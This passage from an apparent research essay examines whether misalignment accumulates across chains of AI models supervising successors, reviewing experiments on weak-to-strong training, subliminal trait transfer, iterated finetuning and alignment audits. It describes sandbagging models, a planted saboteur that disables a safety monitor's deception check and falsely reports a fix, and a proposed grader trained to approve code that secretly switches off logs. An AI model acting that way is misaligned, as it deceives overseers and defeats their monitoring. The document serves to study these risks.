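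Extra steps improve the bound partly because they bring extra data. If the total number of examples is fixed at N, each of T steps gets only N/T of them. The last term then no longer shrinks as T rises, and the sampling error T/√n becomes T^(3/2)/√N, so going from one step to ten multiplies the sampling error by about 32. This is close to the problem of a fixed review budget, and in both cases extra steps look much better when each one brings fresh resources than when they all share a fixed total.

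### Whether the error levels off

*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain how errors can multiply in one case and stay small in another. Its method trains each classifier against the worst shift that could plausibly come next, and limits the possible shifts to data of a known kind. In one case where this works well, the bound on the error at each step is two thirds of the previous bound plus a fixed amount, so the carry-over factor used earlier, r, is 2/3.

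The fixed amount depends on the size of the step and the difficulty of the task. If it is 0.2 percentage points, the error levels off at no more than 0.6%, however many steps there are. If r were 1.5 instead, an initial error of 0.2% would grow to more than 11% in ten steps, even if the steps added no new error. Saberi and colleagues show that, depending on what is known about the data, the error can grow exponentially, grow linearly or stop accumulating.

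Their simplest example has two bell-shaped clusters of data that move a little at each step. The error need not accumulate at all if there are always two clusters, their centres stay at least a certain distance apart, neither moves more than a sixth of that distance in one step, and the classifier is designed to use these facts. If the classifier does not use them, the guarantee is much weaker.

The limit on movement prevents the two clusters from swapping places. If they swapped, a classifier that couldn't detect the change might still separate them perfectly, but with every label reversed. Similarly, a supervisor in a chain might remain very good at telling two kinds of behaviour apart but no longer correctly identify which one people wanted.

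### What carries over to alignment

The most useful lesson from gradual self-training is probably that the number of steps determines little by itself. If a step is so large that the old supervisor's judgements are useless, a smaller step is essential. Once the steps are safely within that limit, the result depends on whether errors grow, add up or fade as each learner trains the next. Independent knowledge of what the answers should look like can determine which of these happens, which is a reason to give each new model some training or testing that doesn't come from its predecessor.

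The bounds themselves don't apply to a chain of supervisors, where the tasks get harder and each new model is supposed to surpass its teacher. In gradual self-training, the examples change but the task stays the same, and the new classifier is no more capable than the old one. Nobody knows how to express the capability gap between two language models as a distance that these theorems could use.

A misaligned model might also hide its errors or behave well only when watched, whereas a classifier that mislabels a photo does neither. The theorems concern average error, which may be a poor guide to rare but serious failures. On the other hand, a model that understands what its users want might correct a bad label, as Christiano hopes, and these simple classifiers can't. So alignment errors could turn out worse or milder than the theory predicts.

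Finally, gradual self-training has inherited errors but no checks between steps. Engels and colleagues include a check at every stage, but no errors that shrink or grow as they pass from one model to the next. A realistic model of a chain would need both checks and inherited errors. Suppose each AI model inherits one and a half times its predecessor's misalignment (r = 1.5), but a check removes part of it before the model becomes a supervisor. The inherited misalignment shrinks from stage to stage only if the check removes more than a third of it. If splitting the review time over more stages makes each check remove less than that, the misalignment grows again, unless the smaller steps also lower r enough.

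## Experiments comparing one large step with several small ones

The mathematical models don't show how much of a supervisor's error a real model would inherit, or whether smaller steps would reduce that error. Four experiments from 2021 to 2024 give some early evidence. Three of the experiments trained language models through one or two intermediate models, and the fourth retrained an image classifier over many more rounds. The language models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so even the strongest was far weaker than the models that now help build their successors.

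### When an intermediate model helps

Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered. Suppose a weak supervisor solves 40% of a set of puzzles, and a stronger model would solve 80% if it trained on the correct answers. If the stronger model solves 60% after training on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered half the gap.

In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, a model sees a position and has to predict the best move. Students only slightly larger than their supervisor could recover more than 40% of the gap, but with the weakest supervisors the figure was close to zero. For any given supervisor, a larger student recovered a smaller share. Small steps should therefore help in chess, and they did. With two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student, accuracy kept rising as the final student got larger, whereas with a single step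 it levelled off. The largest students benefited most. Burns and colleagues plot the improvement for several supervisors and students but don't give a single figure for it.

The same method brought only small improvements in preliminary trials on language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text. It brought none when the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task where students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. A wider gap did not lower the share that students recovered in either case, so there was less to gain from narrowing it.

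The small gains on language tasks are still a little surprising. If every student recovered half the gap between its supervisor and its own ceiling, one large step would recover 50% of the total gap and three equal steps would recover about 71%, because each later student would learn from a supervisor that had already improved on the one before it. Some students in the chain presumably recovered less than half. An intermediate model trained on weak labels may be a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests, perhaps because it repeats the first supervisor's mistakes in a form that is easier to learn.

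Burns and colleagues also measured how often students copied their supervisors' mistakes. On the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of them, which counts against small steps. A supervisor may understand a student better when the student is only slightly larger, but such a student also seems more likely to copy the supervisor's errors. If the same is true of misalignment, a smaller gap at each stage could raise the carry-over factor, r.

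Improving a single step can achieve more than adding steps. In another version of the language experiments, training also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the typical share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, without any intermediate model. But if the student had learned an aim other than the intended one, the same reward would strengthen that aim. Burns and colleagues conclude that simple bootstrapping alone will not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

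### Errors that come with the lesson

A student model can outperform its supervisor and still be worse than it was before training. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares a student with the same model before weak supervision. In one task, small models answer questions in the style of a pirate, and a stronger model has to learn the style without becoming less accurate. This separates what the supervisor is meant to teach from the errors it might pass on.

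For example, someone asks who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon-7B, one of the small models, answers in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. The style is right, but the actor was Paul Newman. A student that imitates this answer may learn to get facts wrong as well as to talk like a pirate.

In the chain, a small model trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. Somerstep and colleagues compared this with refinement, in which the strong model sees a few of the small model's answers, infers the intended style, and writes new answers to train on. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did this for the film question, it kept the pirate's voice and named Paul Newman. The table shows the scores out of ten that GPT-4o gave GPT-4o mini's answers to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

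| First supervisor | Content after the chain | Style after the chain | Content after refinement | Style after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.8 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 5.3 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.1 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 2.9 | 4.5 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The chain usually taught the style well, but the answers were much worse. On a second set of questions, from AlpacaEval, content scores ranged from 3.2 to 7.0 after the chain and from 8.1 to 8.3 after refinement. Somerstep and colleagues conclude that the intermediate model reduced the loss of accuracy somewhat, but not enough.

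Refinement works here because the strong model already contains the information about who was in the film. It would be less reassuring for alignment, because people who are unsure of a model's goals can't safely let it rewrite its own training answers. Any hidden goal could influence the new answers. The chain's weakness is that its supervisors have limited knowledge, although people may have checked their goals.

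Later work by some of the same researchers is more pessimistic about both methods. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show that, under their assumptions about how models produce answers, neither training on weak labels nor refining them reaches the right result even with unlimited data. A third procedure does so in theory, but they consider it impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. They also report that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models' answers to school-level word problems. Their argument concerns a single step, so it doesn't establish that errors build up along a chain. But they could build up, because each stage might add an error that more data can't remove.

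### Where the remaining errors fall

For safety, it also matters whether the supervisor can notice the errors that remain. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment* with what they call a deception score. They trained strong models on a weaker model's judgements about which of two answers was less harmful. They then repeated the training with a second goal that could conflict with the first, such as being helpful, and looked at the questions that the strong model got wrong only after they added this goal.

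The deception score is the share of these new errors that fall on questions the strong model understands and the weak one doesn't. A model counts as understanding a question if, after training on correct labels, it has at least 75% confidence in the right answer. If the second goal causes 100 new errors, and 40 are on questions that only the strong model understands, the score is 0.4.

One of their examples is a question about how to steal electricity from a utility company. One answer lists methods, and the other suggests legal ways to get help with energy costs. The models had the following confidence in the harmless answer:

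| Model | Confidence in the harmless answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on correct labels | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on correct labels | 99% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-2's labels | 53% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on GPT-2's labels and on being helpful | 30% |

This counts towards the deception score, but it could have happened without deception. GPT-2's labels had already lowered Mistral's confidence from 99% to 53%, so the helpfulness training needed only a small effect to change the answer. Weak supervision probably leaves the strong model least certain on the questions that the supervisor didn't understand. Yang and colleagues found that as the strong model's ability increased, the score grew faster than the number of such questions, and they suggest that stronger models are more prone to deceive. That is possible, but the score only measures where errors fall, so it can't establish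 why the model makes them.

Where the mistakes occur still matters, because a supervisor will struggle to correct them on questions it doesn't understand. In one set of tests without an intermediate model, most scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. Yang and colleagues then added a model of intermediate ability between various weak supervisors and Mistral-7B. The scores were consistently lower, and Mistral also became more accurate, but the improvement was limited, and they write that there is still a lot of room to do better. Discarding the labels that the weak supervisor was unsure about did not solve the problem either.

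This supports the idea that a better-informed supervisor leaves fewer areas where errors can go unnoticed. But we can learn little about accumulation from the experiment, because the conflicting goal appeared only when the intermediate model trained Mistral. The intermediate model's own training had no such conflict, so it had no resulting misalignment to pass on. In a real chain, developers would probably want every model to be both helpful and harmless, and the conflict could arise at every stage. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, so some of the differences between individual scores may be due to chance.

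### How many steps are too many

We can't learn much from three models in a row about where extra stages stop being useful. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, Abnar, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) tried longer sequences with an image classifier. It first learned to recognise ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and then had to adapt to altered ones without their correct labels. As in gradual self-training, a new classifier learned from its predecessor's labels in each round, but only from the most confident ones.

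Abnar and colleagues compared this ordinary self-training with their own method, GIFT, which blends the network's internal representations of ordinary and altered images and moves the blend a little closer to the altered images in each round. The table shows accuracy on altered images. Every method had a total of 1,000 training steps, so more rounds meant fewer steps in each.

| Alteration | No retraining | One round | Five rounds | GIFT, 20 rounds |
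|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted by up to the maximum | 55.1% | 67.6% | 80.8% | 85.9% |
| Shifted by at least half the maximum | 26.2% | 42.1% | 65.8% | 72.9% |
| Scaled | 55.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 61.5% |
| Rotated | 38.0% | 40.6% | 39.6% | 43.6% |
| Blurred | 35.1% | 35.5% | 31.1% | 54.5% |

Five rounds of retraining made the classifier much better on shifted images but worse on blurred ones than it would have been with no retraining.

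As Abnar and colleagues added more rounds, accuracy generally improved up to a point, then fell quickly with ordinary self-training but levelled off with GIFT. They suggest that the decline may occur because errors accumulate as each classifier learns from the last, or because each round has too few training steps for the classifier to adapt properly. The useful number of rounds fell when they halved the total number of training steps to 500, which fits the second explanation.

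Abnar and colleagues also ran a test that helps separate the two, giving every round 100 training steps so that adding rounds no longer shortened them. With ordinary self-training, accuracy on shifted images kept rising, which suggests that lack of training time had caused much of the earlier decline. Accuracy on blurred images still fell, probably because all of these images were equally blurred, so there were no easier ones to learn from first. The extra rounds gave errors more chances to spread without narrowing the gap.

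The results on blurred images seem the most relevant to AI development. Adding a stage does not always make each step smaller. Retraining a model on its own judgements without making it more capable might add the risks of another handover but not provide a better supervisor. GIFT did well because it created intermediate cases where none existed. Developers of language models might do the same by training models of several sizes or giving them tasks that gradually get harder.

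Like the theoretical bounds, the comparison does not cover systems that become more capable, because its classifier never did. It also fixed the budget for training, not for human review.

Research on compressing neural networks suggests something similar. In teacher-assistant distillation, a large network trains a medium-sized one, which then trains a small one. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) found in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* that this could work better than training the small network directly when the large network was much bigger than the small one. But Son, Na and colleagues (2021) reported in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* that errors can build up as each assistant learns from the one before. They addressed this by having each network learn from all the larger ones, including the original teacher.

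A chain of supervisors could borrow this idea by keeping earlier models, and the people at the start, involved in later stages. But such a chain runs in the opposite direction, from weak to strong. The first teacher may be the most trustworthy but is also the least able to judge the final student's work.

### A direct test of hidden goals

These experiments mostly measure accuracy, not hidden goals, and even the deception score is a count of wrong answers. None of the four experiments involved giving the first supervisor a lasting hidden aim and following it through the chain, or having people examine each model before it became a supervisor. A chess model that recovers more of the performance gap is better at chess, but that is very little evidence about whether it would pass on a tendency to mislead people.

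A direct test could start with a supervisor that has a known fault. For example, researchers could train a model that grades computer code to approve changes that secretly switch off activity logs, but only when the description of the change doesn't mention logs. They would first confirm that the larger models in the experiment don't already do this. The test could then go as follows:

1. Train the same final model through chains of one, two and four stages, with the same first supervisor and the same total amount of training.
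2. Run some chains without human checks, some with 40 hours of review for the whole chain, and some with 40 hours after every stage.
3. Include chains that start from a supervisor without the fault, and don't tell reviewers which chains are which or what to look for.
4. When reviewers find a fault, let them correct it before the model trains its successor.
5. Measure how often every model approves the harmful changes, including in situations that never came up in training.

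The unchecked chains would show whether the fault fades or grows, and whether the size of the step matters. If the fault were rarer after four small stages than after one large stage, that would support Christiano's hopes for gradual correction. If it became more common or spread to other kinds of code, hidden error amplification would look more likely. Comparing the results of 40 hours of checking per chain with those of 40 hours per stage would show how much harm comes from rushing the checks, which no existing experiment can show.

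The earlier experiments suggest that researchers should repeat each chain many times, put any conflicting goal into every stage, and compare the final model with a copy that never received weak supervision. They should also vary how much training each stage gets, so that they don't mistake a lack of training for accumulated error.

Such a test would take thousands of hours of skilled review. Suppose the final model has the fault in 20% of chains under one design and 40% under another. Researchers would need about 80 faulty chains for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At 40 hours per chain, that is 3,200 hours of review per design, or four times that if each of four stages gets its own 40-hour check.

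A planted fault may also be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers could make the test harder by training the first supervisor to hide the fault from reviewers, but they would still be choosing the fault. The chains without a planted fault could show how often new misalignments arise on their own. But if that happened in 1% of stages, 80 four-stage chains would produce only about three cases, too few to tell which design prevents them best.

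## Whether a misalignment grows, persists or fades in later models

A fault in an early supervisor matters much less if later models inherit little of it, in other words if the carry-over factor, r, is low. Let x(k) be how often model k misbehaves, and let δ be the new misalignment that each stage adds. Then

x(k+1) = r·x(k) + δ.

If the first model is perfectly aligned, the model after n stages misbehaves at a rate of δ(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), or nδ when r = 1. The table compares a long chain and a short one that each add 5% new misalignment in total.

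| Carry-over factor | 50 stages that each add 0.1% | 5 stages that each add 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1.05 | 20.9% | 5.5% |

Much of the disagreement about long chains is about which row is right. Christiano's argument for self-repair needs r to be below 1, so that each extra handover is another chance to repair errors. Clark's calculation treats errors as permanent, so r is 1, and hidden error amplification puts r above 1. The examples in favour of fewer stages also assumed that errors pass on in full, but the case for fewer stages doesn't really depend on that assumption. After five stages the result is between 4% and 5.5% in every row, so a developer who doesn't know r might reasonably prefer the short chain.

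The table uses the same r for large and small steps, but r might depend on the size of the step. If one large step carried over as much of a misalignment as ten small ones together (0.9¹⁰, or 35%, in the first row), the short chain would end at 1.5% in the first row and 17% in the last, and most of the difference between the two chains would disappear.

Even with r at 1.05, a check that removed only a tenth of the misalignment at every stage would hold it to about 1.6%, however long the chain. An r slightly above 1 is therefore dangerous mainly when the checks remove almost none of it.

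### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about r in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave a model a trait by training it on a small set of examples, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated the cycle. The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious optimism about luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice.

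They used three training methods:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, each model answered everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas, and the next model learned to imitate the answers.
2. In synthetic document fine-tuning, each model wrote free-form documents from a neutral opening, such as a teenager winning a science competition. This imitates the way AI-written text on the internet reaches later models.
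3. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the next model learned from pairs of answers to prefer one and avoid the other. The preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, as if users always liked the newest version best.

The language model GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if its score in any cycle from the fourth on was at least 15 points above that of the model with the planted trait.

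| Training method | Starting point of each cycle | What happened to the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Initial model | Mostly persisted or faded |
| Synthetic documents | Initial model | Amplified in 12 of 270 runs |
| DPO | Previous model | Often amplified |
| DPO | Initial model | Mostly did not amplify |

With the first two methods, amplification was rare, and small changes to the setup could stop it. Belief in luck grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. When the first model was trained on 26 examples instead, the belief fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues also repeated some of the supervised runs with new random seeds. When they kept the original first model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 repeats, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they retrained the first model as well, the trait grew in only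 one of 170.

Persistence was more robust. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in one test the trait lasted for 20 cycles. In the simple model, r was close to 1 with plenty of data and often below 1 with little.

Models whose traits grew usually became incoherent at the same time, and one ended up producing little except emojis. This incoherence would protect a developer, because nobody would choose such a model as a supervisor. But some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Models whose traits grew under DPO also remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became very short.

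### Why continual preference training is different

A model that imitates its predecessor has a fixed target and usually falls a little short of it. In continual DPO, each cycle starts where the last one finished and pushes the model further from the initial model in the same direction. Bliss rose strongly in this setup, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment only minimally. Restarting each cycle from the initial model removes the accumulated change. In the one restarted configuration where a trait amplified, its score stopped rising after the second cycle.

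Misalignment seems to grow when the previous model's weights are combined with a preference that always points the same way. Keeping the weights isn't enough on its own, since Roe and colleagues found no amplification when they trained a single model on its own documents without ever restarting.

For a chain of supervisors, this suggests building each new model from a common, trusted starting point instead of training the last supervisor further. A chain that moves to a larger, newly trained network at each stage already does something similar. The risk may be greater within a stage if the developer updates one model many times on feedback from users who like flattery or a grader who likes confident answers. Each of those updates is effectively a handover, although the developer counts the whole stage as one.

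Restarting from a fresh model discards useful learning along with the misaligned trait. It also doesn't correct flaws in the supervisor's judgement, which can produce the same trait in every new model.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to frontier systems. The experiments used quite small datasets and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families with at most 70 billion parameters. No successor was more capable than its predecessor, so the results don't show whether a smaller step in capability lowers r. The traits were also easy to see. A model that gives bad advice only when there are signs that nobody will check would get a low misalignment score, and readers would wrongly conclude that the trait had faded.

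Slow growth could escape notice too. A score of 40 that grew by 5% per cycle would rise by about 14 points over six cycles, short of the 15-point rise that counts as amplification. Over 20 cycles it would grow by a factor of 2.65, so the long bliss test is evidence against growth at that speed. A single handover is much less informative, because researchers would need around 58,000 answers from each model to tell a misbehaviour rate of 10% from one of 10.5% with 80% power.

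### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that removing every sign of a trait from the training data can fail to keep r low. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The numbers contain no reference to cats, yet a student trained on them sometimes starts to prefer cats. According to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), a misaligned teacher can pass on misalignment in the same way, even if the dataset contains no misaligned output.

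Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument is short:

1. The teacher and the student begin with the same weights. A small change d in those weights gave the teacher its trait.
2. Let J describe how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd.
3. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd.
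4. The overlap between this movement and d is dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|², which is never negative.

Learning to imitate the teacher on any subject therefore tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's and so to pass on the trait. The argument covers only a single training step, while real training takes many. It also does not hold if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, because the change d may then have nothing to do with cats.

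Later researchers mostly agree that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger, but they disagree about whether it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) transferred animal preferences between small models whose training histories differed in known ways. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

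| Teacher and student | Students that exceeded the highest control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Results for larger models are similar. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences while prompted to love cats. After training on these sequences, a student built on the same model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one run. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

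Using different base models for a supervisor and its successor may therefore be a useful safeguard, because models with different initial weights would probably share much less through this channel. The protection is weaker for ordinary prose. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered text.

Avoiding LoRA doesn't seem to be enough to prevent subliminal learning. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the main weights unchanged. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, but Tang and colleagues also produced it when they trained all the weights of a small model.

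A teacher model can pass on capabilities as well as preferences through unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that counted letters with 97.6% accuracy answered instructions unrelated to counting. A student built on the same model became almost 17 points better at counting letters after training on those answers, but a student from another model family did not improve.

### When the teacher only grades

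The numbers experiments resemble imitation, but a supervisor may instead grade what the new model writes. Tang and colleagues tested something close to this by having the student write its own continuations of ordinary text while the teacher supplied the probabilities it would have given to each next word. The preference still passed to the student after the researchers screened out text that mentioned the animal, and it did so more consistently than through numbers. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Someone reading the text would have found no sign of the preference, because the influence came from the teacher's probabilities.

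The strength of a trait in the teacher also only imperfectly predicted how strongly the student would inherit it. When the documents used to train the teacher expressed the preference in the first person, the teacher's preference became stronger but the transfer to the student became weaker. So r isn't a fixed property of a trait, and measuring how misaligned a supervisor looks may not show how much misalignment it will pass on.

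A trait can also change when a student model learns it from a teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. A reviewer who tests a new model only for its predecessor's known fault could therefore miss a similar but different one.

Most of this work stops after one student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows longer lines of models and reports that when a trait reached the first student, it decayed slowly in later ones but remained present. That suggests r is a little below 1, similar to the persistence that Roe and colleagues saw in the open. In the simple model, misalignment would then level off, but the effect of an early mistake would fade slowly. At r = 0.95, about half of the original misalignment would remain after 13 stages.

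### Models that learn from their own output

Repeated training can also do damage without any planted trait. In model collapse, generative models that train on their own output lose quality and variety over several rounds. To see why, suppose each generation draws 100 numbers from the previous generation's bell curve and fits a new curve to them. The fitted variance is on average 1% too small, so the average variance falls to about 61% of the original after 50 generations and below 1% after 500.

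Outside data can stop this. If half of the 100 numbers come from the original curve every time, the average variance levels off at about 99% of its first value. Roe and colleagues cite experiments and theory on generative models in which mixing real data with synthetic data also prevents collapse. They also cite two studies in which models improved by training on their own output under certain conditions. A test that discards wrong answers, such as running a program before using it as a training example, adds information the model didn't supply.

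Collapse could cause some misalignment because rare behaviour disappears first. If a supervisor handles one request in 1,000 with special care, a random set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no such case, and the successor may never learn to take that care. Rare bad behaviour can vanish for the same reason, but a developer can't count on losing only bad behaviour.

Roe and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ze Wang and colleagues in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically biased as it trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. They also mention evidence that models trained on their own output come to prefer their own writing more strongly. This preference would be a problem in a supervisor, which would reward successors for sounding like itself.

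It is not obvious why political bias grew in GPT-2 when most planted traits did not grow in newer models.

### The pull of the learner's own tendencies

Iterated learning, a theory of cultural transmission, offers one explanation. Psychologists developed it to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last, and Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. Each learner starts with the same prior, a set of beliefs about which rules are likely. It sees examples from its predecessor, settles on the rule that best fits both the examples and the prior, and produces examples for the next learner.

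A coding model could learn to report every failed test, or to report only the failures that someone will notice. Most examples fit both rules. When the evidence is ambiguous, the model relies on its prior to choose a rule, and the next model treats that guess as evidence. Ren and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a chain of learners eventually settles on a peak of the prior, which is a rule with a higher prior probability than neighbouring rules.

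The first teacher's influence on later models can become small after many stages. Suppose an honest model produces a successor with the second rule 5% of the time, and a model with the second rule produces an honest successor 1% of the time. After 50 stages, the chance that the last model reports every failure is 20% if the first model was honest and 16% if it wasn't.

This could reconcile the experiments. If GPT-2 already leaned in one political direction, repetition would strengthen the lean. The initial model lacked the traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments, so restarting from it each time would tend to make them fade. Large amounts of data would slow the fading, because strong evidence outweighs the prior, and traits did persist better when there were more examples. This reading is plausible, but neither study set out to test it.

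The theory also makes Christiano's hope more precise. A chain of models will repair itself if each new model tends towards helpful, correctable behaviour when its training examples don't settle how it should behave. If the new model instead tends towards pleasing whoever grades it, repeating the process will make the misalignment worse.

Ren and colleagues don't think the outcome is inevitable. They add an interaction phase, in which each learner uses its rule on a task and unsuitable rules drop out. The chain then settles on a peak among the rules that remain. In the coding example, a check that blocked nine in ten of the changes for the worse would raise the final chance of honesty from 20% to 82%. But the check has to tell the two rules apart, and it can't if it looks only at tests that nobody tampered with.

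A real chain of models fits the theory imperfectly. Ren and colleagues note that weak-to-strong training violates the assumption of a shared prior, because the student is a different and stronger model. They think the analysis may still partly hold if all the models were trained on similar text. A more capable model might also favor new rules that no earlier model could have learned, and results from the early stages would not show what effects those rules have.

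### Selection between competing systems

Alignment could become rarer even if every model copied its predecessor perfectly, because some systems spread faster than others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this as natural selection. In their model, an aligned system spends a share c of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself.

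If people no longer control which AI systems spread, and reward aligned and self-directed systems equally, the disadvantage of being aligned lowers the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems by a fraction c in every AI generation. Over a human generation that spans M AI generations, the ratio is multiplied by (1 − c)ᴹ, ignoring occasional shocks that hit all systems at once. With c = 5% and M = 50, about 7.7% of the original ratio remains. Lo and Zhao put M between 25 and 120 at present. With the same c, 28% of the ratio would remain at M = 25 and 0.2% at M = 120.

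Because these are ratios, the aligned systems' share of the population can fall slowly at first. At M = 50, if they start with 99%, they still have 88% after one human generation but 37% after two. In other simulations, where people favoured aligned systems to some degree, the population took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to its final state. Good behaviour soon after people give up control would therefore be weak evidence that it will last.

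Lo and Zhao's result supports the worry about fast successions of models, but unlike the training experiments, it doesn't depend on a student inheriting a fault from its teacher. It is more relevant to a situation in which many companies and customers decide which systems to copy, and the cheapest or most self-promoting ones are copied most. It doesn't describe a chain in which a developer chooses each successor and keeps control throughout.

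Rapid generations can also strengthen alignment if people direct their rewards well. Suppose they reward aligned systems 80% of the time and self-directed ones 20% of the time. If being aligned puts a system at a disadvantage of c, as a share of its normal resources, the reward offsets this once it reaches c/(0.8 − 0.2) of those resources. For c = 5% that threshold is 8.3%, and a larger reward strengthens alignment with each generation.

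Harsh penalties are less reliable. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, serving people uses 10% of a system's resources, appearing to serve them uses 15%, and evaluators misjudge one system in ten. A penalty that removes 30% of the growth of a system judged misaligned favours real alignment. A 90% penalty favours pretence, because evaluators sometimes penalise aligned systems by mistake, while pretenders have used resources to avoid the penalty altogether.

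## What a longer check finds

The fixed-budget examples assumed a formula for how quickly the miss rate falls with checking time, and some assumed that 40% of faults escape a check of any length. Alignment audits, which are searches for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model, provide some real evidence. Researchers can measure how well an audit works by planting a fault and asking people to find it without telling them what it is.

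### Audits that report their hours

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its scoring and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden aim. One model and four teams are too few to show how success depends on the length of the investigation.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set strict time limits in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on a test than they could have. A second team of three or four people had to work out which ones sandbagged.

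The second team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagging model called Cedar, which it described as the only one fit to deploy, and it wrongly suspected all three harmless models. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This raised its score to two out of five, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

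That small improvement is the net result of some larger changes. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance on the test in question. This exposed Cedar, and the team's estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also became less suspicious of one harmless model, but it went from right to wrong about Oak, the other sandbagging model. It ran out of time before it could try the method on the task where Oak underperformed. Later analysis suggests that this would probably have caught Oak, and that training another suspect would have cleared that suspect. More time would probably have helped at that point, because the team finally had a method that worked.

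Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report a much quicker success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. One researcher, working with an AI auditing agent, classified all five correctly within two hours. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur stopped the monitor from looking for deception and then reported that it had fixed the problem. However, none of the saboteurs had been trained to avoid detection.

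| Audit | Human effort | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, practice round with simpler models | 40 person-hours | Transcripts and prompts | Mostly successful, but missed one sandbagging model |
| Taylor and colleagues, main round | 160 person-hours | As above, plus measures of internal activity | 1 of 5 models correct |
| Taylor and colleagues, main round continued | 80 more person-hours | As above, plus training the models | 2 of 5 correct |
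| Treutlein and colleagues | Up to 2 hours | Transcripts from an AI auditing agent | 5 of 5 correct |

The shortest audit had the best result because its faults were the easiest to find, so fitting a trend line to these results would wrongly suggest that longer checks find less. The hours are also not fully comparable, because Taylor's team could prepare its methods before the timed audit began.

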